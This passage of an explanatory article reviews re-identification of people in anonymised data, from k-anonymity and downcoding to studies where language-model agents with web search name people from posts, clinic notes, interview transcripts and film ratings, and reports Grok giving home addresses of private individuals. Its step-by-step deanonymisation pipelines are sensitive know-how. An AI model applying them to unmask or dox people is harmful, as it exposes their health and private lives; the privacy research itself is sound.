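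When Cohen combined the columns, 33,925 students (7.1%) were unique. Many students had not given their gender or birth year, which makes a match less certain, but 9,125 were unique even when a blank could match any value. Cohen then searched LinkedIn for 135 of the easiest cases and identified three, with an estimated confidence of 90 to 95%. An ethics board had forbidden contact with the students, so nobody confirmed the matches. All three had failed to finish at least one course, which their public profiles didn't mention.

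Classmates had a similar advantage to neighbours in the valley, because they could see how often each student posted on the forums. Post counts alone made 120 students unique, and between 23 and 70 classmates could have singled out each of them.

*Towards Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality for High-Dimensional Privacy* (2014) proposes splitting a wide table into fragments with fewer columns each. This allows more detail within each fragment, but a researcher can't relate columns in different fragments. If the clinic put occupation in one fragment and diagnosis in another, nobody could use the data to study occupational disease.

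### Recovering what the custodian generalised

A reader can sometimes work out the original value behind a generalised one from the table itself, which Cohen calls downcoding. For example, suppose a program makes tables 2-anonymous and never generalises more than it must. It produces two rows that both contain "Upper valley", an area with only two villages, Ashgill and Brant. If both patients lived in the same village, the program would have kept that village's name in both rows, since the table would still have been 2-anonymous. A reader who knows how the program works can therefore conclude that one patient lives in each village.

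One such conclusion reveals little, but a table with many columns may allow many of them. Cohen proves that for some data, an attacker can recover every value in every record with probability arbitrarily close to 1. The proof covers the case where the custodian treats every column as a quasi-identifier. In that case l-diversity and t-closeness add nothing to k-anonymity, so they don't stop the attack either.

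Cohen's proof is limited to specially constructed data and an attacker who knows how the values were distributed. A second result covers more natural data, in which records form clusters, but there the attack recovers only part of the table. Cohen did not try the attack on existing anonymisation software and knew of no package that guarantees to generalise as little as possible.

The clinic's table doesn't meet the conditions for the attack, because the clinic generalised more than necessary. The records of the three patients in their fifties could have kept "Dunmere" without reducing k below 3. Applying the same broad categories to everyone blocks this attack, but it also hid the cluster of lung cancer.

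### Text without columns

Patient 7's note is free text, so nobody has decided which of its details are quasi-identifiers. The nurse would probably list age, occupation and home, and might overlook the centenary lunch. Even with a complete list, to reach k = 3 she would have to generalise the note until at least two others shared the same details. It might then contain little more than "older patient, fell, please review medication".

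*Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) applies a version of k-anonymity to individual words, to stop a language model from memorising identifying terms in patient reports. With k = 2, it protects any term that occurs in only one patient's reports, and a higher k protects more terms. In the clinic's files, this rule would probably protect "stiff-person". It would not protect "retired", "schoolteacher" or "fell" if other patients' notes contained them, although together they might still identify Ruth Pellow. Deleting the diagnosis may not be enough, since a model could infer it from the stiffness and the diazepam.

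Another approach is to estimate how many people in the world match the personal details in a text. Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this, called BRANCH, in *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*. A language model first orders the details and works out which depend on others. It then turns them into questions about population statistics, answers the questions and multiplies the results. For Patient 7, this multiplication leaves about three women in the Tarrow valley, even without the diagnosis.

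Zheng and colleagues tested BRANCH on Reddit posts and chatbot conversations. Its estimate of k, the number of people who fit the description, was within a factor of five of the human annotators' figure about 73% of the time. That is useful for telling a thousand people from a million, but in a small community an estimate of five might mean that only one person fits. They also explain that k = 1 means the writer could be identified by someone who already knows them and the events described, such as a close friend, but not by just anyone on the internet.

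Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, used a simplified version of BRANCH to improve a system in which a local model rewrites a user's question before sending it to a more capable remote model. They acknowledge that they did not calibrate the estimates against real population statistics. When the model has too little information to estimate the starting population, their program assumes 400 million, roughly the number of English speakers. If the program used that figure for a text from an obscure valley, it would greatly overestimate k and make an identifying text appear safe. Neither study tested texts from small communities, so how often this would happen is unknown.

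### Counts below 11

Publishers of statistics apply a similar idea when they withhold small counts. The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which run the country's largest public health insurance programmes, suppress any count of fewer than 11 patients. Cohen cites US Department of Education guidance that describes a threshold of three as the absolute minimum and mentions five and ten as safer choices.

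A fixed threshold removes much more information about small places than about large ones. In the Tarrow valley, it would hide every disease that affects fewer than about 1 in 218 residents, compared with fewer than about 1 in 218,000 in a city of 2.4 million. It would remove every count in the clinic's table of 12 patients, including the three cases of lung cancer in Dunmere.

Missing local data has affected residents of Piatt County, Illinois, which has about 16,700 people. Investigate Midwest reported that Caitlin McClain, a local health professional, began collecting cases of glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, after her father-in-law died of it in 2022. By October 2024, she had used obituaries, surveys and conversations with residents to find 30 cases from the previous 20 years. She said she had to do this herself because official data were years out of date and agencies sometimes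 suppressed figures for small counties.

At the national rate of 3.2 cases per 100,000 people a year, a county of this size would have about 11 cases in 20 years. The comparison is rough because McClain's list also includes cases from the area around the county. State health officials said her figures did not indicate a cancer cluster.

Suppression was only part of the problem in Piatt County. The state's cancer registry published some very small numbers, including five brain cancers among men and one among women between 2017 and 2021, so it wasn't applying a strict threshold of 11. McClain counted five women from Monticello who had died of glioblastoma in those years. The counts may differ partly because a registry records where people lived when they were diagnosed, while McClain included people who were "primarily from" the town.

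Suppression can prevent a researcher in another city from noticing a pattern, but McClain could reconstruct much of the suppressed information because families and neighbours already knew who had been ill. When the journalists mapped her cases, they showed only approximate locations to protect privacy.

### k as a minimum check

Defenders of k-anonymity have argued that successful attacks mostly involved badly prepared data and that experts can judge which details are available elsewhere. Cohen chose the students' records partly to answer this argument, because specialists had prepared them to comply with US education privacy law.

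A low k is at least a reliable warning, even though a high k doesn't prove that a record is safe. If only two people fit the obvious details, a custodian can tell there is a problem without a more sophisticated test. The number is also easy to explain. Zheng and colleagues chose it over l-diversity and t-closeness because users can understand a statement such as "there are 1,000 other women in tech in your town".

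*PrivMeSA*, the 2026 medical system in which a local model consults remote specialists, uses k in this way. It treats a patient as re-identified when ten or fewer patients match, a threshold taken from the Medicare rule on small counts. The study also counts how many patients match the combined details of all of someone's visits, the same kind of intersection that exposed Alice's diagnosis.

| Smaller local model (Granite 4.2 8B) | Ten or fewer matches, one visit | Ten or fewer matches, all visits |
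|---|---|---|
| Told to protect privacy, no extra training | 74% | 99% |
| Rewrites each message before sending | 42% | 91% |
| Trained with a reward for keeping k high | 0% | 0% |

Rewriting each message with a stronger local model reduced the share of single visits with ten or fewer matches to 1%, but when the study combined each patient's visits, 8% of patients still had ten or fewer matches. A custodian who checks k separately for each message can therefore miss the risk that builds up over time.

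The threshold would need to be higher for a small community. The registry has about 85 patients for every resident of the valley, and the matching doesn't use home addresses. If the valley's residents resembled those patients, a description that fits ten people in the registry would fit about 0.1 people in the valley. A description would have to fit about 940 registry patients to fit at least 11 residents. The trained system would probably pass this stricter test in a typical case, since the median patient's combined visits matched 3,548 people, or about 41 residents of the valley. But this calculation covers only the clinical and demographic details counted in the study, and leaves out events such as the centenary lunch.

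## How does a language model get from scattered details to a name?

Unlike a neighbour, a stranger who reads Patient 7's note has to work out what kind of person it describes and then find who in the Tarrow valley fits. Researchers showed in 2023 that language models could infer a good deal about the writer of a text. The strongest evidence that models can then find the person's name came in 2026.

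### Inferring what a text leaves out

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight attributes, including age, occupation, income and location. In one of the paper's examples, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn" at an intersection. GPT-4 inferred that the commuter lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre.

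GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right about 95% of the time. A guess counted as right if it matched the label the researchers had assigned by hand after reading the comments. The researchers could use search engines and see which forum each comment came from. GPT-4 could do neither, but by the paper's estimate it cost about a hundredth as much and took about a 240th of the time.

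Staab and colleagues then ran a commercial anonymisation tool over the comments, which masked places, organisations, events and dates. GPT-4 still inferred the right location about 55% of the time, down from 86%. Masking worked best on facts stated outright and fairly well on clues that could be looked up, such as the name of a local event. It worked much less well on clues that took some reasoning.

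An interview transcript from the valley might therefore still contain a dialect word for a sheepfold after all its place names have been removed. It is unknown whether a model would recognise the word. Many people have written about hook turns in Melbourne, a city of millions, but the valley's word may never have appeared online.

Later studies went from inferring people's attributes to identifying them. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used the Netflix film ratings from which researchers had re-identified people long before language models. When given the fewest ratings, their agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for an older matching method.

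### An agent with web search

Lermen and colleagues started with ordinary posts by 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. These users had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers could check whether each identification was correct. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, usernames and personal websites. An AI agent then searched the web for the person the summary described.

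The agent correctly named 226 of the 338, gave 25 wrong names and declined to name nearly all the others. Its recall (the share of identifiable people it named correctly) was 67%, and its precision (the share of the names it gave that were correct) was 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name.

The researchers removed a detail from the profiles if searching for it would lead straight to the account's owner. They kept the names of local businesses, because a search for a café finds the café, not its customers. The same rule would keep the centenary lunch in Patient 7's note, because a search for it finds the school. In a small valley, though, the school's page might name only a handful of guests.

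The agent did less well on two small groups of Reddit users. It named 13 of 25 academics correctly and 5 wrongly. Among 36 people who had asked for comments on their CVs, it named 9 correctly and 1 wrongly. Lermen and colleagues suggest that the CV group was harder because, without direct identifiers, many of its members' comments were general talk about software.

These experiments can't show how much of the success came from the model and how much from the search engine. The researchers therefore built a second system, which does not use the web and works in four stages that they could test separately.

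### Extract, search, reason, calibrate

The second system compares two sets of profiles. In the main test, it started from the LinkedIn profiles of 987 people and searched about 89,000 Hacker News users for each person's account. Someone who knows Ruth Pellow and wants to find her note in a leaked folder would also start from a known person and search pseudonymous records.

The model starts by reading everything a person has posted and writing a short summary of where they live, what they do and what else is distinctive about them. When a Reddit user had written hundreds of comments, a cheaper model first discarded the ones that revealed nothing. The summary favoured traits likely to last, such as a profession or a long-standing hobby, over a passing illness or a job search. Patient 7's note is so short that this stage would change little, but it would be useful for a folder of notes and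 letters about her.

A search then reduces thousands of candidates to a shortlist. An embedding model converts each summary into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program keeps the candidates whose numbers are closest to those of the person it is looking for. "Retired schoolteacher" can therefore match "taught the infants for thirty years", although they share no words. In one Reddit test, the right person ranked first about 60% and in the top 15 about 80% of the time. If the right person is missing from the shortlist, the later stages can't recover them.

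Next, a model reasons about the shortlist. In the Hacker News test, a cheap model read the 100 closest candidates and picked one or none, and a more capable model then checked any match it picked. The paper illustrates the reasoning with invented film reviews. Three candidates have reviewed the same film as the person in question, but only one praises the same actor in the same rooftop scene. Another thought the actor ruined the film, which counts against a match even though the topic is the same.

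In the final stage, calibration, the model attaches a confidence score to each match, and the system gives a name only if the score is above a chosen threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer names, but a larger share of them are correct.

| Method, Hacker News test | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older matching method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extraction and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
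| With reasoning added | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Reasoning roughly doubled recall at 90% precision and multiplied it by ten at 99%. It apparently helped mainly by rejecting people who merely resembled the target, which matters most to someone who must avoid mistakes. However, a few confident errors would noticeably change the 45.1% recall at 99% precision, because it represents about 445 correct names and allows only four or five wrong ones. In a separate experiment on pool size, the same paper reports 33.0% recall for the full pool at the same precision.

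For large batches, Lermen and colleagues also tried ranking the proposed matches in a tournament, in which a model compared two at a time and judged which was more plausible. On Reddit histories split in two by date, this raised recall at 99% precision from 20.3% to 38.4%. The tournament made results worse in another test, where the ranking model was smaller than the one that had produced the confidence scores. A tournament needs many matches to compare, so it might help someone with a thousand clinic notes but would be useless to someone who has only Patient 7's.

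### More details, more people

In another experiment, recall rose with the number of details that two sources had in common. Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who had discussed films in both the site's main film forum and smaller, more specialised ones. They treated each user's posts in the two places as if they came from different people, then had the system pair them up again using only opinions about films.

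| Films discussed in both places | Users | Recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% |
| 2 to 4 | 3,693 | 8.4% |
| 5 to 9 | 1,118 | 23.2% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% |

Users with ten films in common had probably also written more about each one, so the number of films may not explain the whole increase. The table also can't be used as a scale for clinic notes. Patient 7's note might share only three details with the school's web page, but "retired schoolteacher" rules out far more people than liking a popular film does.

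The number of candidates had a smaller effect than the arithmetic of small populations might suggest. In the Hacker News test, the full system's recall at 90% precision was 68.3% with 1,000 candidates, 63.2% with 10,000 and 55.2% with 89,000. The decline is roughly a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the pool size:

Recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(N)

Recall falls by about nine percentage points with each tenfold increase in the number of candidates, or by about fourteen for search without reasoning. With a pool of 2,400, the population of the Tarrow valley, recall is about 68%, only 13 points higher than with a pool of 89,000.

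One likely reason is that a long posting history contains so many details that hardly anyone else fits it, even among 89,000 people. The system then fails mostly because the two profiles have too little in common, and removing other candidates doesn't fix that. A smaller pool should help much more with a short note that has only a few ordinary details. This is an inference, because the researchers did not vary profile length and pool size together.

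Lermen and colleagues also extended the line beyond their data, to a recall of about 45% with a million candidates and 27% with 100 million. But Rocher and colleagues tried similar straight-line forecasts on other identification techniques and found that they could be far too high or far too low. The valley's pool of 2,400 is within the range that Lermen and colleagues measured, so estimating recall there doesn't require such a forecast. However, their candidates came from all over a large website, and neighbours who attended the same school and worked for the same two employers may be harder to tell apart.

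### Why the test profiles were easy

Researchers can score a re-identification only if they already know who the person is, which limits whom they can study. People who link their Hacker News account to LinkedIn aren't trying to stay anonymous, so they have probably revealed more about their work than someone with a reason to hide would, and those details remain in their posts after researchers delete the usernames.

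Splitting one account into two avoids this problem, but both halves then come from someone writing under the same username with the same habits. In the test that split histories by date, the researchers left a year between the halves so that the system couldn't match people through comments on the same news. Even so, someone who opens a second account to say different things would be harder to match than someone who kept posting on the first.

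Lermen and colleagues therefore accept that their recall may be too high for typical pseudonymous accounts. They expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over better, since a well-calibrated system should decline to answer when it has little evidence. That seems reasonable for large websites, but in a small community the system may have information on only some residents. If Ruth Pellow appears nowhere online but another retired teacher in her sixties has written a blog about the valley, the blogger may look like an excellent match.

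Clinic notes also differ from all these profiles because the nurse wrote a few lines about someone else, while the test subjects had often written hundreds of comments about their own lives. The results show that a model can connect scattered details, but they don't provide a recall figure for notes like Patient 7's.

### When the right person may be missing

How far anyone can trust a proposed name depends on whether the right person was among the candidates at all. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this:

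Precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)A)

Here π is the share of records whose subject is in the candidate pool. Among these records, the true match rate T is the share for which the system names the right person, and the false match rate M is the share for which it names someone else. Among records whose subject is not in the pool, the false alarm rate A is the share for which the system gives a name when it should have declined.

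Suppose T is 0.6, M is 0.05 and A is 0.02. These invented rates illustrate what happens to 10,000 records as the pool becomes less complete.

| Subjects who are in the pool | Correct names | Wrong person chosen | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,000 | 500 | 0 | 92% |
| 1 in 2 | 3,000 | 250 | 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 600 | 50 | 180 | 72% |
| 1 in 100 | 60 | 5 | 198 | 23% |

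The system performs equally well in every row. In the bottom row, though, 9,900 records have no correct answer, so even a 2% false alarm rate produces three times as many wrong names as right ones. To restore 90% precision without losing any correct names, the false alarm rate would have to fall below 0.02%.

Someone who wants reliable names can raise the confidence threshold and accept fewer of them. Lermen and colleagues tested this on the Reddit histories, using versions of their system without the tournament. At 90% precision, recall fell to about 9% when only one person in 10,000 had a match. They warn that estimates for such rare matches vary a good deal.

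A small community whose residents are all on a list is like the case in the top row of the table. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (Huang, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) calls this a closed-world setting, where the true person is certain to be among the candidates. Anyone who holds the clinic's patient list can be sure that Patient 7 is on it, so false alarms of the kind in the last row cannot occur, and the only possible mistake is to confuse her with another patient.

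The list also has to include details about each person. An electoral roll might show that Ruth Pellow lives in the valley but not that she taught at the school or fell at the lunch.

An outsider who relies on the web has a much less complete pool of candidates. If only one patient in ten appears online in enough detail to match a note, the invented rates give a precision of 72%, and every wrong name belongs to a resident who does appear online. The comparison between a listed valley and an unlisted one is inferred from the formula, and none of these studies measured π for a real community.

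Huang and colleagues developed a way to express such doubts as a shortlist of names. An auditor first runs an attack on records whose subjects are known and checks how far down the attacker's ranking each true person appears. The auditor then sets a cut-off that would have included the true person in, say, 90% of cases, and applies it to new records. If the shortlist for a record contains only three people, the record is risky even if the attacker's top guess is wrong. Huang and colleagues compare this approach to guidance from Ontario's privacy commissioner that uses a risk threshold of 0.09, or about one in eleven.

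The 90% is an average over many similar records, so any particular shortlist may not contain the right person. It also holds only for the kind of records, the model and the tools that the auditor tested. A new model or a fresh copy of the web requires a new calibration.

### Where a model gets its local knowledge

To name someone in the valley, a model needs facts about the people who live there. It may have learned some of these facts in training, it may find others on the web, and a user may type in the rest.

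A model has probably memorised little about people like Ruth Pellow. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) tested what models produce when given a person's name. For well-known people, the larger models were reliable on basic facts such as date of birth but often wrong about medical conditions. For 303 ordinary EU residents, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reached at least 60% accuracy on only 11 of 50 features. These included gender, hair colour and languages, some of which a name alone may suggest. The test was also fairly easy, since its prompts included the first two letters of the correct answer among random alternatives.

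Re-identification requires a model to go from facts to a name, rather than from a name to facts. *AgentDoxx* measured this with 822 invented interviews, each built from public information about a real person who had answered questions from the public on Reddit. Without web search, three models named between 15% and 28% of these people, and a weaker fourth model named 2.8%. With search, the best models named 47% to 48%. Everyone in the sample had a public presence online, so even the lower figures are probably too high for a retired teacher who has never sought attention.

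Without search, a model may also be overconfident. Two of the models in *AgentDoxx* appropriately made far fewer confident identifications when they lost web access. But the names that a third, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, gave with its highest confidence were correct 99% of the time with search and only 55% without it.

Web search can help a model find people it never encountered in training, provided that someone has written about them. In *AgentDoxx*, finding the right page was the main obstacle. Even the best model found the person's name for only 53% of the interviews, but once the name appeared in the search results, the models identified the person 91% of the time. When a model had the right name in its results and still chose another person, it usually named a specific individual, which linked the interview to a real stranger.

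How easy a person's page is to find depends partly on how their life is documented. Counting only confident answers, models named professors 51% of the time on average and actors 6%. A professor's university, field and publications appear together online and point to one person, whereas an actor shares each credit with a whole cast. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026), a study in which testers tried to identify people from their web searches, targeted people such as lawyers, who often have detailed biographies online. It notes that the risk may be lower for people with less public information.

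Chatbots can find pages about ordinary people, even though less is published about them than about public figures. *Dear chatbots, don't fuel data broker driven doxxing* (Sherman, 2026) describes a test in which the technology site Futurism asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, for the addresses of 33 people who were not public figures. Grok gave correct, current home addresses for at least 10. The journalists started from names, so this was not re-identification.

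In a small community, the useful pages are likely to be obituaries, local news and school or club newsletters. An obituary for Ruth Pellow's husband could mention that his widow taught at the village school. Caitlin McClain used obituaries to find cancer cases in Piatt County, and Sweeney used newspaper reports to match hospital records, so these sources can identify people. Neither used a language model, and no study cited here measures how often a model finds a resident of a small place this way. Some local newspapers are available only in print, behind a paywall or in a private Facebook group, where a search engine won't find them.

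A user who lives in the valley can give the model details that are not on the web. Lermen and colleagues suggest that people who post under a pseudonym ask whether a team of smart investigators could work out who they are. One former pupil would be enough to identify Patient 7. The clinic's receptionist could paste the note into a chat, describe the four retired teachers who attended the lunch and ask which of them it fits. The model would then only have to compare four short descriptions with the note, without searching for candidates.

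No experiment described here tested that situation. The closest result comes from the smallest pool in the Hacker News test, which had ten candidates. The system reached 90% recall at 90% precision, but it had much longer profiles to work with. Huang and colleagues found that the size of their shortlists changed sharply with how much the attacker already knew.

The receptionist's descriptions could also be wrong, and the model would have no independent way to check them. If she forgot that Ruth Pellow was at the lunch and listed four other women, the model could give no name or the wrong one.

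## How often have models identified people in de-identified records?

Measured success rates range from one person identified across 7,673 court judgments to 99% of a group of film viewers, when the model had eight of each viewer's ratings. The tests used very different records, different search material and different definitions of success, so a rate means little without the details of its test. None used records from a small community.

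### Clinical notes

In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested real notes from NYU Langone, a large hospital system in New York City. They collected 222,949 notes about 170,283 patients and ran them through software that removes names, dates, addresses and other protected details.

The paper uses a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, to explain why de-identification may not hide the patient. Who a person is affects three kinds of information that go into the note: protected details such as date of birth, medical details such as a diagnosis, and everything else, such as hobbies. De-identification removes only the arrow from the protected details to the note. A reader can still use the diagnosis or hobby to infer what kind of person the patient is, and from that infer the missing details. In the paper's example, a note omits the patient's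 birth date and postal code but mentions that the patient is pregnant and loves dressage, so she is an adult woman who probably lives somewhere wealthy. In the same way, a reader can connect the centenary lunch in Patient 7's note to the valley, even if the nurse deletes the place name.

To measure how much the remaining text reveals, the researchers trained a language model to predict which borough each patient lived in. They report the result as an AUC, or "area under the curve". The AUC for Brooklyn is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen Brooklyn patient a higher score than a randomly chosen patient from elsewhere. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect model gives 100%. The researchers combined the AUCs for the five boroughs and a sixth category, "others", into a weighted average.

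| Text given to the model | AUC for borough |
|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 50.00% |
| Diagnosis only | 58.57% |
| De-identified note | 78.35% |
| Note with identifiers left in | 82.78% |

The diagnosis alone reveals a little about where someone lives, because health varies between neighbourhoods. Restoring the identifiers raised the AUC by only 4.43 points, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of the re-identification risk lies in text that custodians consider safe to share. That may be true for predicting boroughs, but knowing someone's borough does not identify them. Some of the signal may also be specific to this hospital system, which has three sites. A standard phrase that staff use at only one site could reveal roughly where a patient lives.

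The researchers then tried to find individual patients. Their model predicted six attributes from each de-identified note: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether their postal area was rich or poor, and the year and month of the note. A program looked up everyone on a patient list who matched the predictions and picked one of them at random. With the best settings, this method had a 0.34% chance of picking the right patient, compared with at most 0.0091% for a baseline that always guessed the most common value of each attribute. For the roughly 17,000 patients in the test, that is about 58 correct picks instead of one or two.

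Jiang and colleagues expect the real risk to be higher, for two reasons. First, the model was BERT, which Google released in 2018 and which is tiny by current standards, with 110 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). Second, the random pick ignored everything else in the note, whereas anyone reading Patient 7's note with a patient list would look for a retired schoolteacher among the women of the right age.

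The researchers also made the task easier by assuming that the attacker had a complete list of patients, including each patient's insurance and when staff wrote each note. A hospital employee or someone with a stolen database might have such a list, but an ordinary voter list contains neither detail.

Jiang and colleagues also apply the 0.34% rate to the 278 million people who live in US cities and estimate that more than 800,000 are exposed. This stretches the result too far, because the rate depends on the length of the list. If a list is ten times as long, with ten times as many matching people, the chance of picking the right one falls to a tenth, and the total number of correct picks stays about the same. So a single national list would yield several hundred correct picks at most, unless the model could also tell which city each note came from. To reach 800,000, an attacker would need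 notes about every city dweller and a separate, complete patient list for each hospital.

By the same reasoning, the re-identification rate would be higher in a small place. Borough would be useless in the Tarrow valley, but the other five attributes have 960 possible combinations, an average of one for every 2.5 of its 2,400 residents. Someone who got all five right would often have only a few candidates left. Nobody has tested this, and BERT would rarely get all five right, because the month of a note was among the weakest signals it detected in New York. A reader of Patient 7's note has less to guess, because the note mentions March and May.

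An older system matched a much larger share of notes. In *DIRI*, Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024) used records of heart-failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine, also in New York. They trained two small embedding models, one for notes and one for patient profiles, to place each note close to its own patient's profile. The profiles could include an address, a date of birth and a record number. The system picked the right patient from a database of several thousand people for 9% of the notes, even after the best of three de-identification tools had masked more than 20% of the text.

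However, Morris and colleagues chose a note for each patient that contained as many of the profile's details as possible, so the notes were not typical. When they had used each patient's first note, an early version of the system matched only 5%. Choosing richer notes and letting the system read more of each one raised this to about 90% with almost nothing masked. The 9% therefore applies to unusually revealing notes that had been heavily masked.

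The individual cases they examined are more relevant to the valley. About half of the correct matches among heavily masked notes depended on quasi-identifiers. The system identified one patient from age, gender and city of origin alone, because nobody else in the database shared all three. It also gave some wrong matches a probability of 95% or more, even when the note still contained an address or a birth date. The database covered several thousand people, about as many as live in the valley, but they shared a disease rather than a school or an employer, and the system never had to distinguish between neighbours.

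Neither hospital study gave a model access to the web, and neither used a model anywhere near as capable as those of 2026.

### Interview transcripts

Researchers in four studies have tried to identify people in the interviews with professionals that Anthropic published in December 2025. An AI interviewer conducted all 1,250 interviews, and Anthropic redacted some details before release. The 125 scientists who took part each described a recent research project, often at length.

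| Study | Transcripts attempted | Matches counted | How the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* | 24 scientists who mentioned published work | 6 (25%) | Read the transcript against the publication |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists who discussed past research | 9 (27%) | Read the transcript against the academic's profile |
| Ko and colleagues | Scientists' interviews | 6 | Required several clues and outside evidence to agree |
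| *AgentDoxx* | All 1,250 interviews | 43 (3.4%) | Required the same name in at least three of four runs |

None of the researchers had a list of the participants' real names, so every match in the table is a judgement. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li checked seven matches that the model had rated "very high" confidence. Six agreed with the publication on methods, timeline, team and technical vocabulary. Li left out the seventh because the project was probably still under review, although the model had found earlier papers by what looked like the same group. A correct match to a thesis gives one name, but a correct match to a paper with five authors leaves five candidates. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

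Lermen and colleagues' agent proposed names for 11 of the 33 scientists. The researchers rejected two because the transcript contradicted the academic's profile. Counting the other nine as correct gives a precision of 82%. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can fully verify the accuracy of their result or Li's.

Ko and colleagues also confirmed six identities, but they can't tell whether these are the same six people as in the other study because neither study published names. In one case, their agent matched a scientist's description of a research philosophy to almost the same wording in a public profile. Redacting names and paper titles would not have prevented this match.

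*AgentDoxx* covers all the interviews, so it comes closest to a rate for ordinary professionals. In its main analysis, the model named a specific person with high confidence in 72 transcripts, but 30 of those names did not recur consistently when the researchers ran it again. A separate analysis added one match, bringing the total to 43. Repeating the runs helps filter out random errors, but not mistakes the model makes every time, such as naming a well-known researcher instead of an obscure colleague who does similar work. The 3.4% could also be too low, because the study can't count people the model missed. Confirmed matches were more common among scientists than among other workers, and only three were creative professionals.

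When Li reported the findings, Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the public release of their raw transcripts and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". The company then clarified the dataset's description but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026.

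Li objects that participants may still have expected anonymity. The interviewer had told people in the general workforce group that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Some scientists criticised colleagues or admitted to doubts about their own technical skills. The participants' consent to publication allowed Anthropic to release their words, but it doesn't show that they understood how easily someone could identify them. Patient 7 is in a weaker position, because she did not write the note and may not know that anyone shared it.

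In *AgentDoxx*, the best models identified the person in 47% to 48% of the 822 generated interviews, whose subjects are known. This was about 14 times the rate for the real interviews. Much of the difference comes from the study's design. For the generated interviews, the researchers chose people with public web pages and told the model writing the interviews to include as many personal details as it naturally could. About half of the details listed for each person appeared in the conversation. The real interviews included many people with little or no public record of their work, and the researchers searched for them with a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini.

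The generated interviews are better evidence of how much models have improved. On 143 interviews that at least one model had solved, GPT-4.1 Mini from April 2025 named 42% of the people, and GPT-5.6 Terra from July 2026 named 95%. Both could search the web. The newer models' confidence ratings were also fairly reliable. Across the six strongest set-ups, between 18% and 45% of all proposed names were correct, compared with between 89% and 97% of those the model marked as high confidence. Someone with a thousand transcripts could therefore discard the doubtful names and keep a short list that is mostly correct.

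### Film ratings, searches and chats

Ko and colleagues, whose InferLink benchmark tests whether agents link records unprompted, also repeated two well-known attacks on older data. One used film ratings that Netflix had released without names. They drew 1,000 users at random and gave an agent a few of one user's ratings. To imitate a friend's imperfect memory, they changed half of the ratings by one star and the dates by up to three weeks. The agent had to find that user among the 1,000 without searching the web.

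| Ratings known | Older method, 14 days | Older method, 21 days | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.0% | 60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 90.5% | 91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7% | 97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 8 | 98.3% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

The older method counts two dates as a match if they differ by no more than a fixed number of days. The paper's headline comparison is between GPT-5's 79.2% and the older method's 56.0% with a 14-day limit. The 21-day limit seems fairer, since the dates could be off by that much, and it reduces GPT-5's lead from 23 percentage points to 19. Claude 4.5 did worse than the older method when it had only two ratings, and its results varied widely between the three samples. Ko and colleagues found that Claude 4.5 often left several candidates unresolved, while GPT-5 made better use of weak evidence, such as which date was closer.

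With eight ratings, a better model had almost no room to improve the results. Language models made the largest difference when there was little evidence, and a short clinic note may be a similar case. The agent needed only plain-language instructions, not a specially written matching program. However, the right user was always among the 1,000, and success meant finding an anonymous record, not a name.

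The other attack used searches that the internet company AOL had released in 2006 with users' names removed. Ko and colleagues excluded people who had searched for their own names and picked 40 long search histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests. An agent built on Google's Gemini read each history and searched the web. It produced ten identities that the researchers could confirm from public evidence. In one case, only one person fitted the combination of searches about a specialised profession, local institutions and particular venues.

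The researchers chose the most promising histories, so the result of ten out of 40 can't be generalised to all AOL users. It could also be too low for those 40, since some of the web pages that would have confirmed an identity in 2006 have probably disappeared. The result shows that local details can identify someone many years later. Identifying the person also links them to everything else in their history, including searches about illness, debt or a family crisis.

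In the last test, a model selected 30 conversations that contained personal matters from 1,916 ChatGPT conversations, and the researchers masked names, email addresses and file names. The agent could combine clues from different conversations. Most led only to a broad group of people. In one case, however, a rough location and an employer suggested a set of people, the job and research topic narrowed it to one group, and publications left a few candidates. The timing of events mentioned in the chats then matched one person's public career history.

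These chats came from the researchers' own group, which had at most 12 possible users, so they could check the name against the membership and confirm that it was correct. They used the small group only for this check. The agent had to find the person on the open web, helped by the person's publications, so this was not a test on a tiny community. One success in 30 conversations also doesn't give a rate per person, because the researchers didn't know how many people had written them.

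### Court judgments

Courts in many countries remove names before they publish judgments, but newspapers may have reported the same cases. In *Anonymity at Risk?*, Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) tested whether language models could recover the names removed from 7,673 judgments from 2019 by Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court. The court agreed to check a limited number of guesses against the real identities.

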